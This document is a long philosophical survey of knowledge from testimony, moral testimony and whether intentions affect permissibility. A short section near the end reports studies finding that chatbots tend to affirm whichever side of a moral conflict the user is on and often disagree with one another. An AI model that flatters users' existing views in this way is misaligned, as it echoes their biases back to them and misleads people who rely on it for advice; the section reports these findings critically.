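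A better reason to doubt that Randy knows is that his belief is safe only because of the size of the farm. Neither Fred's guess nor anything Randy noticed helps explain why Randy is right. Similarly, in the broken thermometer case, Thom's beliefs about the oven were safe only because a hidden helper kept adjusting the oven, and Thom didn't seem to know the temperature.

### A speaker in a Gettier case

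Gettier's Smith has good evidence for his belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but he doesn't know it. If he tells his wife, she doesn't know it either, because she is relying on his conclusion, which is still true only by coincidence. The same goes for Nadia's brother if Nadia trusted the faulty field guide.

But sometimes a hearer has information that rules out an error the speaker avoided only by luck. Graham imagines a library that employs clumsy twins, Judy and Trudy. Susan works with Judy and doesn't know she has a twin. Both twins are shelving books nearby when Susan sees Judy knock over a statue. Bill hears the crash from the next section and phones to ask what happened, and Susan says that Judy knocked over a statue. Susan doesn't know that it was Judy, because it could easily have been Trudy and she couldn't have told the difference. But Bill can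 tell the twins apart and was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, so he seems to know that it was Judy.

Pelling gives a similar example with barns. John, like Henry, is in a county full of barn facades, and he telephones a friend to say that he can see a red barn. The facades used to be red too, so he could easily have been looking at one. But his friend knows that somebody has just repainted them all blue, so the friend can learn from John that there is a real red barn there.

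A defender of Necessity can rightly say that Bill's knowledge comes partly from what he saw himself, but he also needed Susan's word, because he saw only that Trudy was somewhere else. Necessity holds only if it is restricted to what people learn from a speaker's word alone, and people rarely rely on a speaker without also using some information of their own.

In another of Goldberg's cases, Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning but puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. His visitor Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right, but only because Frank forgot to empty the carton that day. Frank is in the kitchen, however, and would have corrected her if it had been empty. Goldberg therefore concludes that Sonny's belief is safe and that he can know there is milk, even though Mary could easily have been wrong.

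Lackey objects that when Sonny first believes his mother, Mary, the belief isn't safe, because Frank hasn't yet had time to object. Once Frank has had time and stayed silent, the belief may be safe, but it no longer rests only on what Mary said. Madison adds that if Frank's presence makes Sonny's belief safe, it also makes Mary's statement safe, since she would have withdrawn it as soon as Frank objected.

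*Testimony and Knowledge from Non-Knowledge* (Luzzi 2019) defends Goldberg's case against Lackey's criticism. It also uses defeaters to compare learning from speakers who don't know with inferring things from premises one doesn't know. If Sonny heard about Frank's habit, he would start to doubt Mary. If he then learned that Frank had been listening and had kept quiet, he could be confident again, but his reason would now be Frank's silence. Alves made the same point about the stopped clock, so anyone who accepts his argument should probably deny that Sonny learned about the milk from Mary.

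Even if Sonny does know, the case is less damaging to the transmission view than it first appears. Frank, who was there, knows that there is milk in the carton, and his knowledge makes Sonny's belief safe. Sonny's knowledge would therefore come from Frank rather than from the speaker.

### Learning from a false statement

Goldberg argued in 2001 that a hearer can gain knowledge even from false testimony. Since nobody can know a falsehood, what the hearer learns must differ from what the speaker said. Goldberg therefore urged philosophers to study every case in which testimony conveys information, including those where the hearer's belief differs from the speaker's statement.

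Suppose the lecturer who miscounted his audience phones the conference organiser and says there are 53 people in the room. She has printed 100 handouts and concludes that there are enough. If he can know that there are enough despite his miscount, it is hard to see why she can't.

Alternatively, the hearer may notice the mistake. A visitor from the city might run up to a shepherd and say that there is a wolf among the sheep. The shepherd knows that there are no wolves in the country and that the visitor is honest but ignorant about animals. The shepherd correctly concludes that there is a large dog in the field. He has learned this from the visitor, who didn't know it and hadn't even thought of it.

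Neither example refutes Necessity as stated above, which concerns only the proposition the speaker asserts. A defender can say that both hearers make an inference. The organiser infers that there are enough handouts from a premise she accepted on the lecturer's word, so her case raises the counter-closure dispute again, with one more person involved. The shepherd treats the visitor's statement as evidence, as he might treat his dog's barking, without accepting it.

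Necessity still holds, but it now covers less of what people learn from each other. People often correct or weaken what someone tells them before believing it. A hearer can therefore avoid a speaker's mistake, even when the hearer couldn't have learned the truth without the speaker.

### Statements, beliefs and information

In Lackey's view, these cases show that philosophers should focus on whether the speaker's *statement* is reliable, rather than on what she believes. A statement can be reliable even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Mrs Smith follows accurate notes, so she would not easily tell her pupils something false, whereas Wishful Ralph could easily say something false, whatever he believes.

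Lackey invented Bertha to show how much a speaker's statements can differ from her beliefs. Bertha has a brain injury that makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon can't repair the damage, so he secretly adds a second lesion that makes her misidentify animals in a way that cancels out her lies. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, intending to deceive, says she saw a deer. Almost everything she says about animals is now true, and Lackey thinks people can learn about animals from her.

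The case of Bertha is less convincing than the case of the teacher, because somebody who found out about her would be horrified to have relied on her, at least until he heard about the second lesion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example, in which a computer-generated voice phones a customer about suspicious activity on her credit card. If belief requires consciousness, as many assume, the computer believes nothing, yet the customer can surely learn about her account from the call. Defenders of the transmission view can reply that this is not really testimony, because a machine can't vouch for anything. Even so, the customer might have had the same experience and formed her belief in the same way if a human employee had called her.

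Graham shifts the focus from the speaker's statement to the hearer's understanding of it. He holds that communication conveys information, and that a hearer can know that P if she would not easily have taken a speaker to be saying that P unless P were true. His example is Alan in Malibu, whose colour experiences and colour words are both inverted. A blue sky looks yellow to Alan, and he believes it is yellow, but he calls yellow "blue". When his friend Eddie calls from Chicago, Alan says the sky is "blue", and Eddie believes it is blue. Strictly speaking, Alan has said that the sky is yellow, which is false. Lackey would therefore deny that Eddie's knowledge is testimonial, but Graham counts it as testimonial because the information reached Eddie reliably.

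Some defenders of the transmission view accept that the hearers in such cases learn something, but say the hearers merely treat the speaker as a reliable sign, as one might predict the weather from the behaviour of animals. This fits a hearer who has worked out that the speaker's statements tend to be true, but not Mrs Smith's pupils, who simply believe her. Graham points out that nothing in the pupils' minds need change if we replace her with a teacher who believes the lesson. So if they would be relying on that teacher's word, they are relying on Mrs Smith's too.

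Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner object that relying on a speaker involves believing that she knows what she is talking about. Mrs Smith's pupils are wrong about that, and on the "no false lemmas" theory nobody can gain knowledge by relying on a falsehood. As Graham and Bachman reply, that theory has its own problems, including the cases of knowledge from falsehood. The pupils' mistake also resembles the lecturer's miscount. They are wrong about what their teacher believes, but they still hear the truth because she teaches from accurate notes. By contrast, what Ralph's colleague believes about the score depends entirely on the assumption that Ralph knows it. Luzzi also rejects Fricker's position that knowledge from testimony is always second-hand.

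Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial authority and knowledge transmission*, criticise both halves of the transmission view. They argue that Necessity and Sufficiency together entail a requirement that conflicts with the standard (Bayesian) rule for updating degrees of belief, because the two principles neglect what the hearer thought beforehand. That prior opinion can make a large difference. Suppose a speaker is ten times more likely to say that the library is closed if it is closed than if it is open. Under the Bayesian rule, the hearer multiplies her prior odds by ten. If she thought it 50% likely that the library was closed, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%. If she thought it only 1% likely, they go from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%.

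So the same words from the same speaker can nearly settle the matter for one hearer and leave another doubtful. A defender of Sufficiency can reply that the principle was meant to cover only hearers who end up believing the speaker. Necessity is harder to defend in a similar way, because a hearer who already has a lot of evidence may need very little from the speaker, perhaps less than the speaker would need in order to know.

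### Whether trust needs evidence

So far the hearers have mostly had good reason to trust the speaker, but philosophers disagree about whether they need one. *Reductionists*, whose tradition goes back to David Hume, say that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. *Non-reductionists*, who follow Thomas Reid, say that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

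Reductionists worry that non-reductionism permits gullibility. In one of Lackey's examples, a man sees some aliens drop a notebook that appears to be written in English and to describe tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. He has no evidence that the report is false, but he also has no idea whether these aliens tell the truth, make jokes or write fiction. Believing the notebook would be foolish, yet the non-reductionist principle seems to allow it.

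Burge's argument for trust has much the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his reasoning would work just as well in a world where speakers were usually wrong, and it isn't plausible that people there would be entitled to trust each other.

Non-reductionists say that their opponents demand evidence that hardly anybody has. To learn that people generally tell the truth, you can check what Alice says by asking Bill, but then you have to trust Bill. James Van Cleve replies that he has checked thousands of statements for himself, such as where the toilets were or whether there was beer in the fridge. He adds that the number of successful checks matters, not how small a share they are of everything he has been told. A critic can still ask whether success in checking everyday statements is evidence that people are right about ancient history.

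*Local* reductionists require only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. That is easier to get, but may still be too much to ask. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, and a three-year-old has had little chance to check her parents' record. Van Cleve accepts that small children's beliefs of this kind aren't justified. Goldberg suggests instead that the adults around a child do some of the checking for her, by keeping false statements away from her or correcting them.

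In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker starts from the idea that knowledge must be reliable. People often lie or make mistakes, so a hearer who might easily meet false testimony needs a filter that would lead her to reject it. The filter need not involve conscious reasoning, and she wouldn't need one in an environment with no false testimony. In experiments, people are generally bad at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying. Fricker replies that these results don't show that people filter badly in everyday life, where they can use what they know about the speaker and the situation.

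Others think it is a mistake to ask for evidence. On the *assurance view*, a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her and takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it that isn't evidence. Lackey objects with a case of eavesdropping. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears. Your friend has assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see how your belief could be any better than Evelyn's.

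Lackey's own proposal requires the speaker's statement to be reliable and the hearer to have some reason to trust it, though only enough to make trusting it not irrational. This is plausible because each requirement guards against a different failure. The first rules out the case of Ralph's colleague, who has an excellent reason to trust him but gets an unreliable statement. The second rules out the case of the man who finds the aliens' notebook, because he has no reason to believe it even if it is perfectly accurate.

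### Trusting a good source for a silly reason

Suppose Leila asks a station guard when the last train leaves. He knows it leaves at 11:40 and tells her so. She believes him because his badge number ends in seven, which she considers a sign of honesty.

Leila can see that the man works for the railway and has no reason to mislead her. This gives her good reason to believe him, but it isn't why she believes him. A reductionist will therefore compare her to Miss Not, the juror who ignored the evidence and relied on the defendant's looks.

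Non-reductionists should judge Leila much as reductionists do, unless they want to say that a hearer's actual reasons never matter. On their view, she had a right to take the guard's word without evidence about him, since she had no reason to doubt him. They need not conclude that her belief is justified, though, because she didn't exercise that right. She trusted him because of his badge, and would have trusted a liar with a seven on his badge just as readily.

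If Leila would have believed the guard anyway and the seven only made her more comfortable, she is like the juror with two bases. Her superstition is a fault, but it doesn't stop her from knowing when the train leaves.

Lackey argues against Sufficiency with a different kind of hearer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no reason to doubt this, but he would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving.

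Graham and Bachman point out that defenders of Sufficiency never meant it to cover hearers who trust irrationally, which is why the principle mentions *proper* trust. Lackey's verdict is also open to question, because Kevin knows where he is moving and isn't inclined to lie about it, so Quinn could not easily have been wrong. Quinn arguably knows where Kevin is moving, even though a less honest friend could easily mislead Quinn.

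Bad luck in a hearer's surroundings can also threaten their knowledge, even when their trust is sensible. In another of Lackey's cases, Pierre is visiting Chicago and asks Zoe the way to the Sears Tower. She knows the way and tells him, but everybody else on that street is a liar or incompetent, and he would have believed any of them. This is Henry's case with speakers in place of barns, so people who think Henry knows he is looking at a barn should also say that Pierre knows the way.

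### Which defects reach the hearer

Nick Leonard has shown that a hearer doesn't simply inherit the speaker's grounds, whether good or bad. Suppose two detectives, Dell and Doris, are investigating a theft. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each infers that there was exactly one thief, and tells you only that. You seem clearly justified in believing them. But if you had inherited their evidence, you would have conflicting evidence about who did it and much less reason to think that there was only one thief.

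A speaker can also fail to know something for a reason that doesn't affect her hearer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's adaptation of another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later mentions it to Fred. She doesn't know that there was a badger, because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. But her eyes were working perfectly and Fred has never heard of the drops, so he seems to know. If it was wrong for Persia to believe what she saw, it may also have been wrong for her to report it, but that is a criticism of her and doesn't make her report any less reliable.

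Conversely, a hearer can fail to learn a truth from a speaker who knows it. Fred Dretske describes George, who can unerringly recognise a Médoc, a wine from the Bordeaux region, by its taste. He can recognise Chianti too, but he thinks that Tuscany is in Bordeaux and that Chianti is therefore a Bordeaux wine. After drinking a Médoc at a party, he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. George knows that he did, but Dretske argues that the friend doesn't, because George would have said the same thing after drinking Chianti.

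A defect in the speaker's reasons therefore undermines the hearer's knowledge if, because of it, the speaker could easily have said the same thing when it was false without the hearer or anybody else catching the mistake. Wishful thinking usually does this, and so does George's confusion about Tuscany, even though George himself still has knowledge. Mrs Smith's disbelief and Persia's disregard for her doctor don't, because what Mrs Smith says still depends on good notes and what Persia says still depends on good eyesight. In Susan's case, the defect would have undermined most hearers' knowledge, but Bill had seen the other twin and would have caught a mistake.

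By this standard, Nadia's brother doesn't know that the mushrooms are poisonous, since she would have said the same about a basket of oyster mushrooms. He would be better off asking the experienced picker who recognises death caps by sight but cites the mistaken rule about white gills when asked how. If he takes her word that these are death caps, he can know that they are, because her word depends on her ability to recognise them. But if he wants an argument and believes her only because the rule about white gills convinces him, he doesn't gain her knowledge, because his belief rests on her mistake.

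## Taking a moral conclusion on someone else's word

If a station guard says that the last train leaves at 11:40, a traveller with no reason to doubt him can believe him. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Even if the friend is right, many philosophers find something deficient in Eleanor's belief. They would see no problem if she had taken the same friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

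In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral verdict that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". The puzzle is why it would be odd to trust such a verdict if doing so can give us knowledge. Most people allow exceptions for children, who may take their parents' word about right and wrong, and for adults who have good reason to distrust their own judgment. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. She thinks he should believe the women he lives with when they say that a man who wants to move in is sexist, even if he can't see why.

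Unlike Nadia's rule about white gills, a reliable friend's word is good evidence for Eleanor's belief that eating meat is wrong. But her friend's word isn't what makes it wrong. If eating meat is wrong, that is presumably because of something like the suffering of animals, and Eleanor's belief doesn't rest on that.

### Hills on moral understanding

Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. What Eleanor lacks, in her view, is *moral understanding*, a grasp of why a moral conclusion is true. Suppose for the sake of example that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer. Someone who understands this believes that eating meat is wrong and that the suffering is the reason. In the right circumstances, she can also:

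1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as buying fur, from similar facts;
5. give the right reason when told only that eating meat is wrong; and
6. give the right reason when told only that buying fur is wrong.

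Understanding why something is wrong takes more than memorising the reason, because it includes the ability to apply that reason to other cases, such as fur. If the friend had added "because farming makes animals suffer", Eleanor might have known why eating meat is wrong and still had no idea what to think about fur. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice and not by being told. *Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) accordingly distinguishes teaching by "transmission", which gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, from teaching by "propagation", which gives her first-hand knowledge.

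Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly when they have nobody to ask. She also thinks it matters for acting well. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest. Hills imagines one who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to what *makes* it right, so Hills thinks he doesn't act for the right reasons. Whether he deserves less credit as a result is a question for the next section. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", whereas Eleanor relies on someone else's judgment.

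The list of abilities may be too demanding. In *Moral understanding and knowledge*, Riaz (2014) describes Sara, who has spent years listening to people's troubles and advising them. Her judgments are subtle and usually right, but she isn't articulate and can rarely say much in support of them. She resembles the experienced mushroom picker who can't explain how she recognises a death cap. Riaz says Sara understands why certain acts are wrong, and that understanding why they are wrong is just knowing why they are. On this view, understanding comes in degrees because people can know more or less of the explanation.

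In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa also finds Hills's account too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. Sara does seem to have the abilities for which Hills valued understanding, since she can judge new cases correctly and respond to the features that matter. Being able to explain one's judgments is useful, especially to other people, but it is less clearly part of judging well.

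### Other explanations of the oddity

A simpler explanation is that there is no moral knowledge for Eleanor's friend to pass on. Hills replies that the friend could still pass on a true belief, or a better justified one. Ruling that out would require denying that there are any moral truths or justified moral beliefs, and then it would be sensible to stop making moral judgments. But people who tell Eleanor to think for herself want her to make her own moral judgment.

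If the transmission view is right about train times, two arguments that moral knowledge exists but can't pass from one person to another don't show that the view is wrong about morality. The first is that moral knowledge is practical. Some of it may be, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, but *that* one should be kind is an ordinary proposition, and it is hard to see why nobody could learn it from someone else. The second is that people can't really understand a moral claim unless they know the reasons for it. Hills answers that she can understand the statement "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about it.

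Robert Hopkins agrees that Eleanor can get knowledge from her friend, but thinks a further norm forbids her to use it. In a passage that *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes, he says such a norm may keep a hearer from "the legitimate formation of moral belief". He suggests the norm requires people to grasp the moral reasons for themselves.

This explains why more evidence of the friend's reliability wouldn't remove the oddity. But if Eleanor must not believe that eating meat is wrong until she sees why, she apparently has to ignore her friend's warning when she decides what to eat. It seems more reasonable for her to skip the meat and keep thinking.

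Sarah McGrath stresses that moral experts are hard to identify. People can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check a moral adviser's answers they have to work out the right answers themselves, using the same judgment they hoped to improve on. Hills doubts that this fully explains why people refuse to defer. Besides thinking that the adviser may be wrong, they think they should work the question out themselves. Moral disagreement also gives them as much reason to distrust themselves as to distrust their friends.

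Robert Howell thinks the problem lies in the hearer's character. Someone who learns from a friend that she ought to help the needy may feel no urge to help them, and her new belief may have little connection with her other moral beliefs. Hills responds that the same can happen to someone who "just sees" that helping is right, and that a belief taken on trust can be a first step towards a more integrated outlook. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks a moderate suspicion of moral testimony is correct but rejects all the leading explanations for it, including those based on understanding and virtue.

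### When it is right to defer

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing especially wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust. She begins with everyday examples. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. A journalist about to leave for a conflict zone can't decide whether avoiding her family's questions would amount to lying. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks someone whose judgment they trust, and this seems perfectly sensible.

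These people may know all the relevant non-moral facts. For example, the couple may know that the richer parents would happily pay but still be unsure whether it would be fair to ask.

Sliwa gives two reasons for relying on someone else here. The first is bias, since the schoolgirl is likely to make excuses for her friends, and if she tries to correct for this she may overreact to harmless jokes. The second is skill. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice, and some people have had more of it. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for example, may be quicker to notice an unfair arrangement.

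Hills would say that the couple are taking *advice*, which they assess on its merits, rather than simply deferring. Sliwa replies that a biased person should perhaps avoid further reflection, because it gives her a chance to talk herself out of the answer. She adds that people often think critically about non-moral testimony too. If a doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, his patient shouldn't just believe him.

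Sliwa then explains away the examples that make deference look bad. In one, a man on a lake shore sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. Sliwa argues that the call is bizarre because he should already know the answer, but that since he doesn't, it is better for him to ask.

Eleanor's question is hard, so her ignorance isn't shocking. Sliwa thinks the trouble is that thoughtful people disagree about meat, and Eleanor would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had happened to ask a different friend. The owner of a disputed Monet has the same problem when he can't tell which of the experts is right. In other cases, the trouble is that the person asking has a bad motive, such as wanting someone to blame if things go wrong.

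She replies to McGrath that people can't independently check most of their other sources either. Nobody can test someone else's eyesight without relying on their own senses, or someone else's mathematics without relying on some mathematics. Eleanor needs only a reason to think that her friend is reliable on this question, not proof that the friend is a moral expert. She might get that reason by asking related questions or by learning that the friend has thought hard about it.

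Sliwa's point about disagreement doesn't fully explain Eleanor's case, because we can stipulate that her friend is reliable about meat and that Eleanor knows this. Something still seems to be missing, and Hills explains it well. Eleanor wouldn't know what to say about fur. But this doesn't show that she was wrong to believe her friend. As *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) objects, relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and it is unclear why Eleanor would understand any better if she ignored her friend. A student who has looked up the answer to a problem can still work out why it is correct.

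By 2013 the two sides were fairly close. Hills wrote that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Sliwa agreed that a perfect moral agent would never need to ask, but thought the rest of us would be silly to imitate one.

### Whether understanding can survive luck

Hills has another argument for separating understanding from knowledge. A school has received a set of very inaccurate history books, and by chance one pupil gets the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. According to Hills, she doesn't know that he was responsible for those deaths, because she could so easily have picked up a different book, and so she doesn't know why he was evil. Hills thinks she can still understand why he was evil.

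The example derives from one of Jonathan Kvanvig's, which *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) discusses at length. A reader learns from an accurate book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America, although most other books on the subject are full of errors. Kvanvig argues that this kind of luck rules out knowledge but not understanding, which requires only that the reader's beliefs be true and that she see how they fit together. She can answer any question about the Comanches correctly, so she understands their dominance even if she doesn't know the facts behind it.

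Grimm replies with cases where luck seems to prevent understanding too. In one, Albert has unknowingly drunk a hallucinogen. He hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking over a vase, and by coincidence the same thing is really happening in front of him. All his beliefs about it are true and he connects them correctly, but he doesn't seem to understand why the vase fell.

In another case, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut, which shatters, and she concludes that the hammer shattered it. His usual trick is to heat the anvil and bring the hammer down just as the chestnut is about to explode from the heat. Today he forgot to heat the anvil, so Becky is right, but on any other day she would have given the same explanation and been wrong. Grimm says that she lacks understanding for the same reason that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

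Pritchard takes a position in between. Suppose a man finds his house on fire and asks a fire officer what caused it. She gives him the right answer, but the street is full of partygoers dressed as fire officers, any of whom would have given him a wrong one. Pritchard says the man understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why. This is environmental luck, because he did get his answer from a real officer. Albert's luck is the kind found in Gettier's own stories, and Pritchard agrees that it rules out both knowledge and understanding. Becky's case is harder for him, because the hammer really did break the chestnut and the luck was in which day she walked in.

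Riaz compares the case of the history books to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Seen in one way, the pupil learned the truth from a good book, so she both knows and understands why Stalin was evil. Seen in the other, she was merely lucky, and she neither knows nor understands why. Riaz objects that Hills sees the case in one way when she asks about knowledge and in the other when she asks about understanding.

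Ordinary people's judgments give Hills and Kvanvig little support. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, found that luck had only a weak effect on whether people attributed either knowledge or understanding. They found no evidence that people were readier to attribute understanding than knowledge when luck was involved.

The pupil was lucky only in learning a historical fact, that Stalin killed millions. She would have seen that killing millions of people makes someone evil whichever book she had picked up. To test whether *moral* understanding can come by luck, we need a different example, such as a child who happens to grow up with the one sensible teacher in a cult. If the child learns to tell cruelty from discipline and can apply the distinction to new cases, she has that ability even if she could easily have missed learning it, just as someone can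 swim even if he found the only competent instructor in town by accident.

But to understand a particular case, one needs the facts about it as well as the ability. *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013) argues that understanding requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, and that the usual examples don't specify how much of this ability the lucky person has.

### Moral advice from language models

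People now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT moral questions. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped plan tests of their ethical reasoning, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. McGrath's worry applies here, since preferring someone's answers isn't evidence that they are right.

Chatbots can offer arguments, and a user who assesses one for herself is taking advice in Hills's sense. If the argument is good, it doesn't matter what produced it. But many users may not be assessing the arguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received moral advice with or without an argument, and learned that it came from either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice influenced their judgments even when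 no argument came with it. One suggested explanation is that a dilemma is a burden and people welcome any advice that relieves them of it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people decide response by response whether to defer. Neither the system's past performance nor the presence of good reasons was enough to explain when they deferred. The researchers worry that users accept whatever seems good enough, and consider this a poor way to treat moral advice.

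*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that good answers to moral questions don't show that a system has any moral understanding. (A later section covers this distinction between performance and competence.) But someone who only wants to know what is right may not need a chatbot to have that understanding. The chatbot does need to meet the standard Mrs Smith met when she taught evolution, which is that it would not easily say something false.

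There is some reason to think that chatbots don't meet this condition on hard questions. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, different models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas, so a user might have received a different answer from another company's product, much as Eleanor might have from another friend. The other found that models tend to affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user is on. Newer models may behave differently, but this tendency would undermine one of Sliwa's main reasons for deferring. The schoolgirl asks someone else because she is inclined to excuse her friends. If a chatbot tells her that they are only teasing, but would tell the new classmate that they are bullying her, its answer repeats the schoolgirl's bias instead of correcting it.

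## Right acts done for the wrong reasons

Some people do the right thing without caring whether it is right. Kant's honest shopkeeper charges every customer a fair price, but only because a good reputation brings in business. John Stuart Mill imagined someone who saves a drowning man in the hope of a reward. Mill defended utilitarianism, which is roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.

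One can ask whether such an act was permissible, whether the decision to do it was reasonable, and whether the agent deserves credit for it, and the answers can differ. An act can be permissible whatever we think of the agent for doing it. It is permissible for the shopkeeper to charge a fair price, and it makes business sense, but few people would praise him for his honesty.

Mill held that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is right even if he does it for the money. As Arpaly notes in *Moral Worth*, Mill still thought that the motive makes a great difference to what we should think of the rescuer. A critic asked Mill about a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant's act is different, because the rescue is only the first step in something far worse than letting the man drown. He therefore distinguished a person's *intention*,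 which is what she sets out to do, from her *motive*, which is the feeling that makes her want to do it. He thought that the intention affects whether the act is right, but that the motive doesn't unless it changes what she does. Some later philosophers have argued that even intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible.

### Whether intentions affect permissibility

The best-known argument that intentions matter relies on the *doctrine of double effect*. This doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means to that good.

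Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* is a pair of papers, and the first, by T. M. Scanlon, begins with hospital cases that seem to support the doctrine. Here are two of them:

- A hospital has enough medicine to cure either one very sick patient or five others with the same fatal disease. The doctors give it to the five, and the one dies.
- The hospital could cure the one patient, and nobody else needs the medicine. But five other patients need organ transplants. The doctors withhold the medicine so that he will die and they can use his organs.

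Nearly everyone thinks that the doctors may withhold medicine from one patient in the first case but not in the second, even though in both cases he dies and five people live. The difference seems to be that his death is a side effect in the first case and part of the plan in the second.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1999 that permissibility doesn't depend on intentions. Suppose a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that would relieve it, though the drug would also kill him. Thomson thinks it would be absurd if the doctor had to ask herself whether she intends his death as a way of ending his pain or merely foresees it. Even a doctor who dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death may give him the drug. Her attitude is a serious moral fault, but it is no reason to make the patient wait for another doctor. *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*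 cites Thomson's own name for her position, the "Irrelevance-of-Intentions-to-Permissibility Thesis".

Scanlon largely agrees. In his example, a military commander asks the prime minister for permission to bomb a munitions factory. The raid will kill some civilians who live nearby, and their deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that it depends on whether the commander intends the deaths or only foresees them.

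Scanlon therefore needs another explanation of the hospital cases. Doctors have a duty to give a dying patient the medicine he needs, but the duty has exceptions. He argues that five other patients' need for the same medicine justifies an exception, but that the usefulness of the dying patient's organs does not. The doctors' intentions don't change this. Giving the scarce medicine to the five would be permissible even if the doctors did it because they hated the one. Scanlon thinks people blame the intention because they confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it to criticise how someone else decided.

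A defender of double effect can ask *why* the usefulness of someone's organs doesn't justify an exception. If the answer is that nobody may use another person's death as a means, then something very like the doctrine has returned. But Thomson has a case against that answer too. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track that leads back to them. One man is on the loop, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. Diverting it seems permissible, although the plan works only because the trolley hits the man. (Frances Kamm has questioned whether the bystander really intends the collision.)

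*Intention and Impermissibility* (2007) describes a more general strategy that Scanlon also uses. He takes an impermissible act, removes the bad intention, and imagines that the agent was merely careless. If you have good grounds for thinking that your neighbour is trying to kill his wife, you may not buy him rat poison, even if you do it thoughtlessly. So your intention isn't needed to explain why buying it is wrong. This is persuasive about the poison, but it doesn't show that a bad intention could never make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Scanlon himself allows for exceptions. According to *Threats and Offers* (2008), he discusses a case of sexual harassment in which somebody uses a threat to influence another person's choice. The threat changes what the choice means for the person making it.

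In *Intention and permissibility*, Saemi (2009) sets out Matthew Hanser's opposing view. Hanser agrees that intentions don't affect which *kinds* of act are permissible, but he thinks they affect whether a particular person acts permissibly on a particular occasion. In his view, people's acts embody practical reasoning, and someone acts permissibly if and only if no moral consideration undermines or defeats whatever support her reasons give her act.

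By this standard, the shopkeeper acts permissibly, since profit is a good reason to charge a fair price and nothing defeats it. The same goes for Mill's rescuer. But the doctor who relishes her patient's death acts impermissibly, because the pleasure of being rid of him can't justify giving him a lethal drug.

Saemi objects that any harmless act could then become impermissible. For example, sticking pins in a doll would be impermissible if someone did it hoping to kill an enemy by magic.

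In *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning*, Hlobil offers one way to avoid this. He proposes that an act is permissible for someone if she has a good piece of practical reasoning available that leads to it, even if she doesn't use it. The malicious doctor could have reasoned from her patient's pain and his wishes, so she may give him the drug. Hlobil requires only that the doctor have good reasons, whereas Hanser requires her to use them. This difference resembles the one between propositional and doxastic justification.

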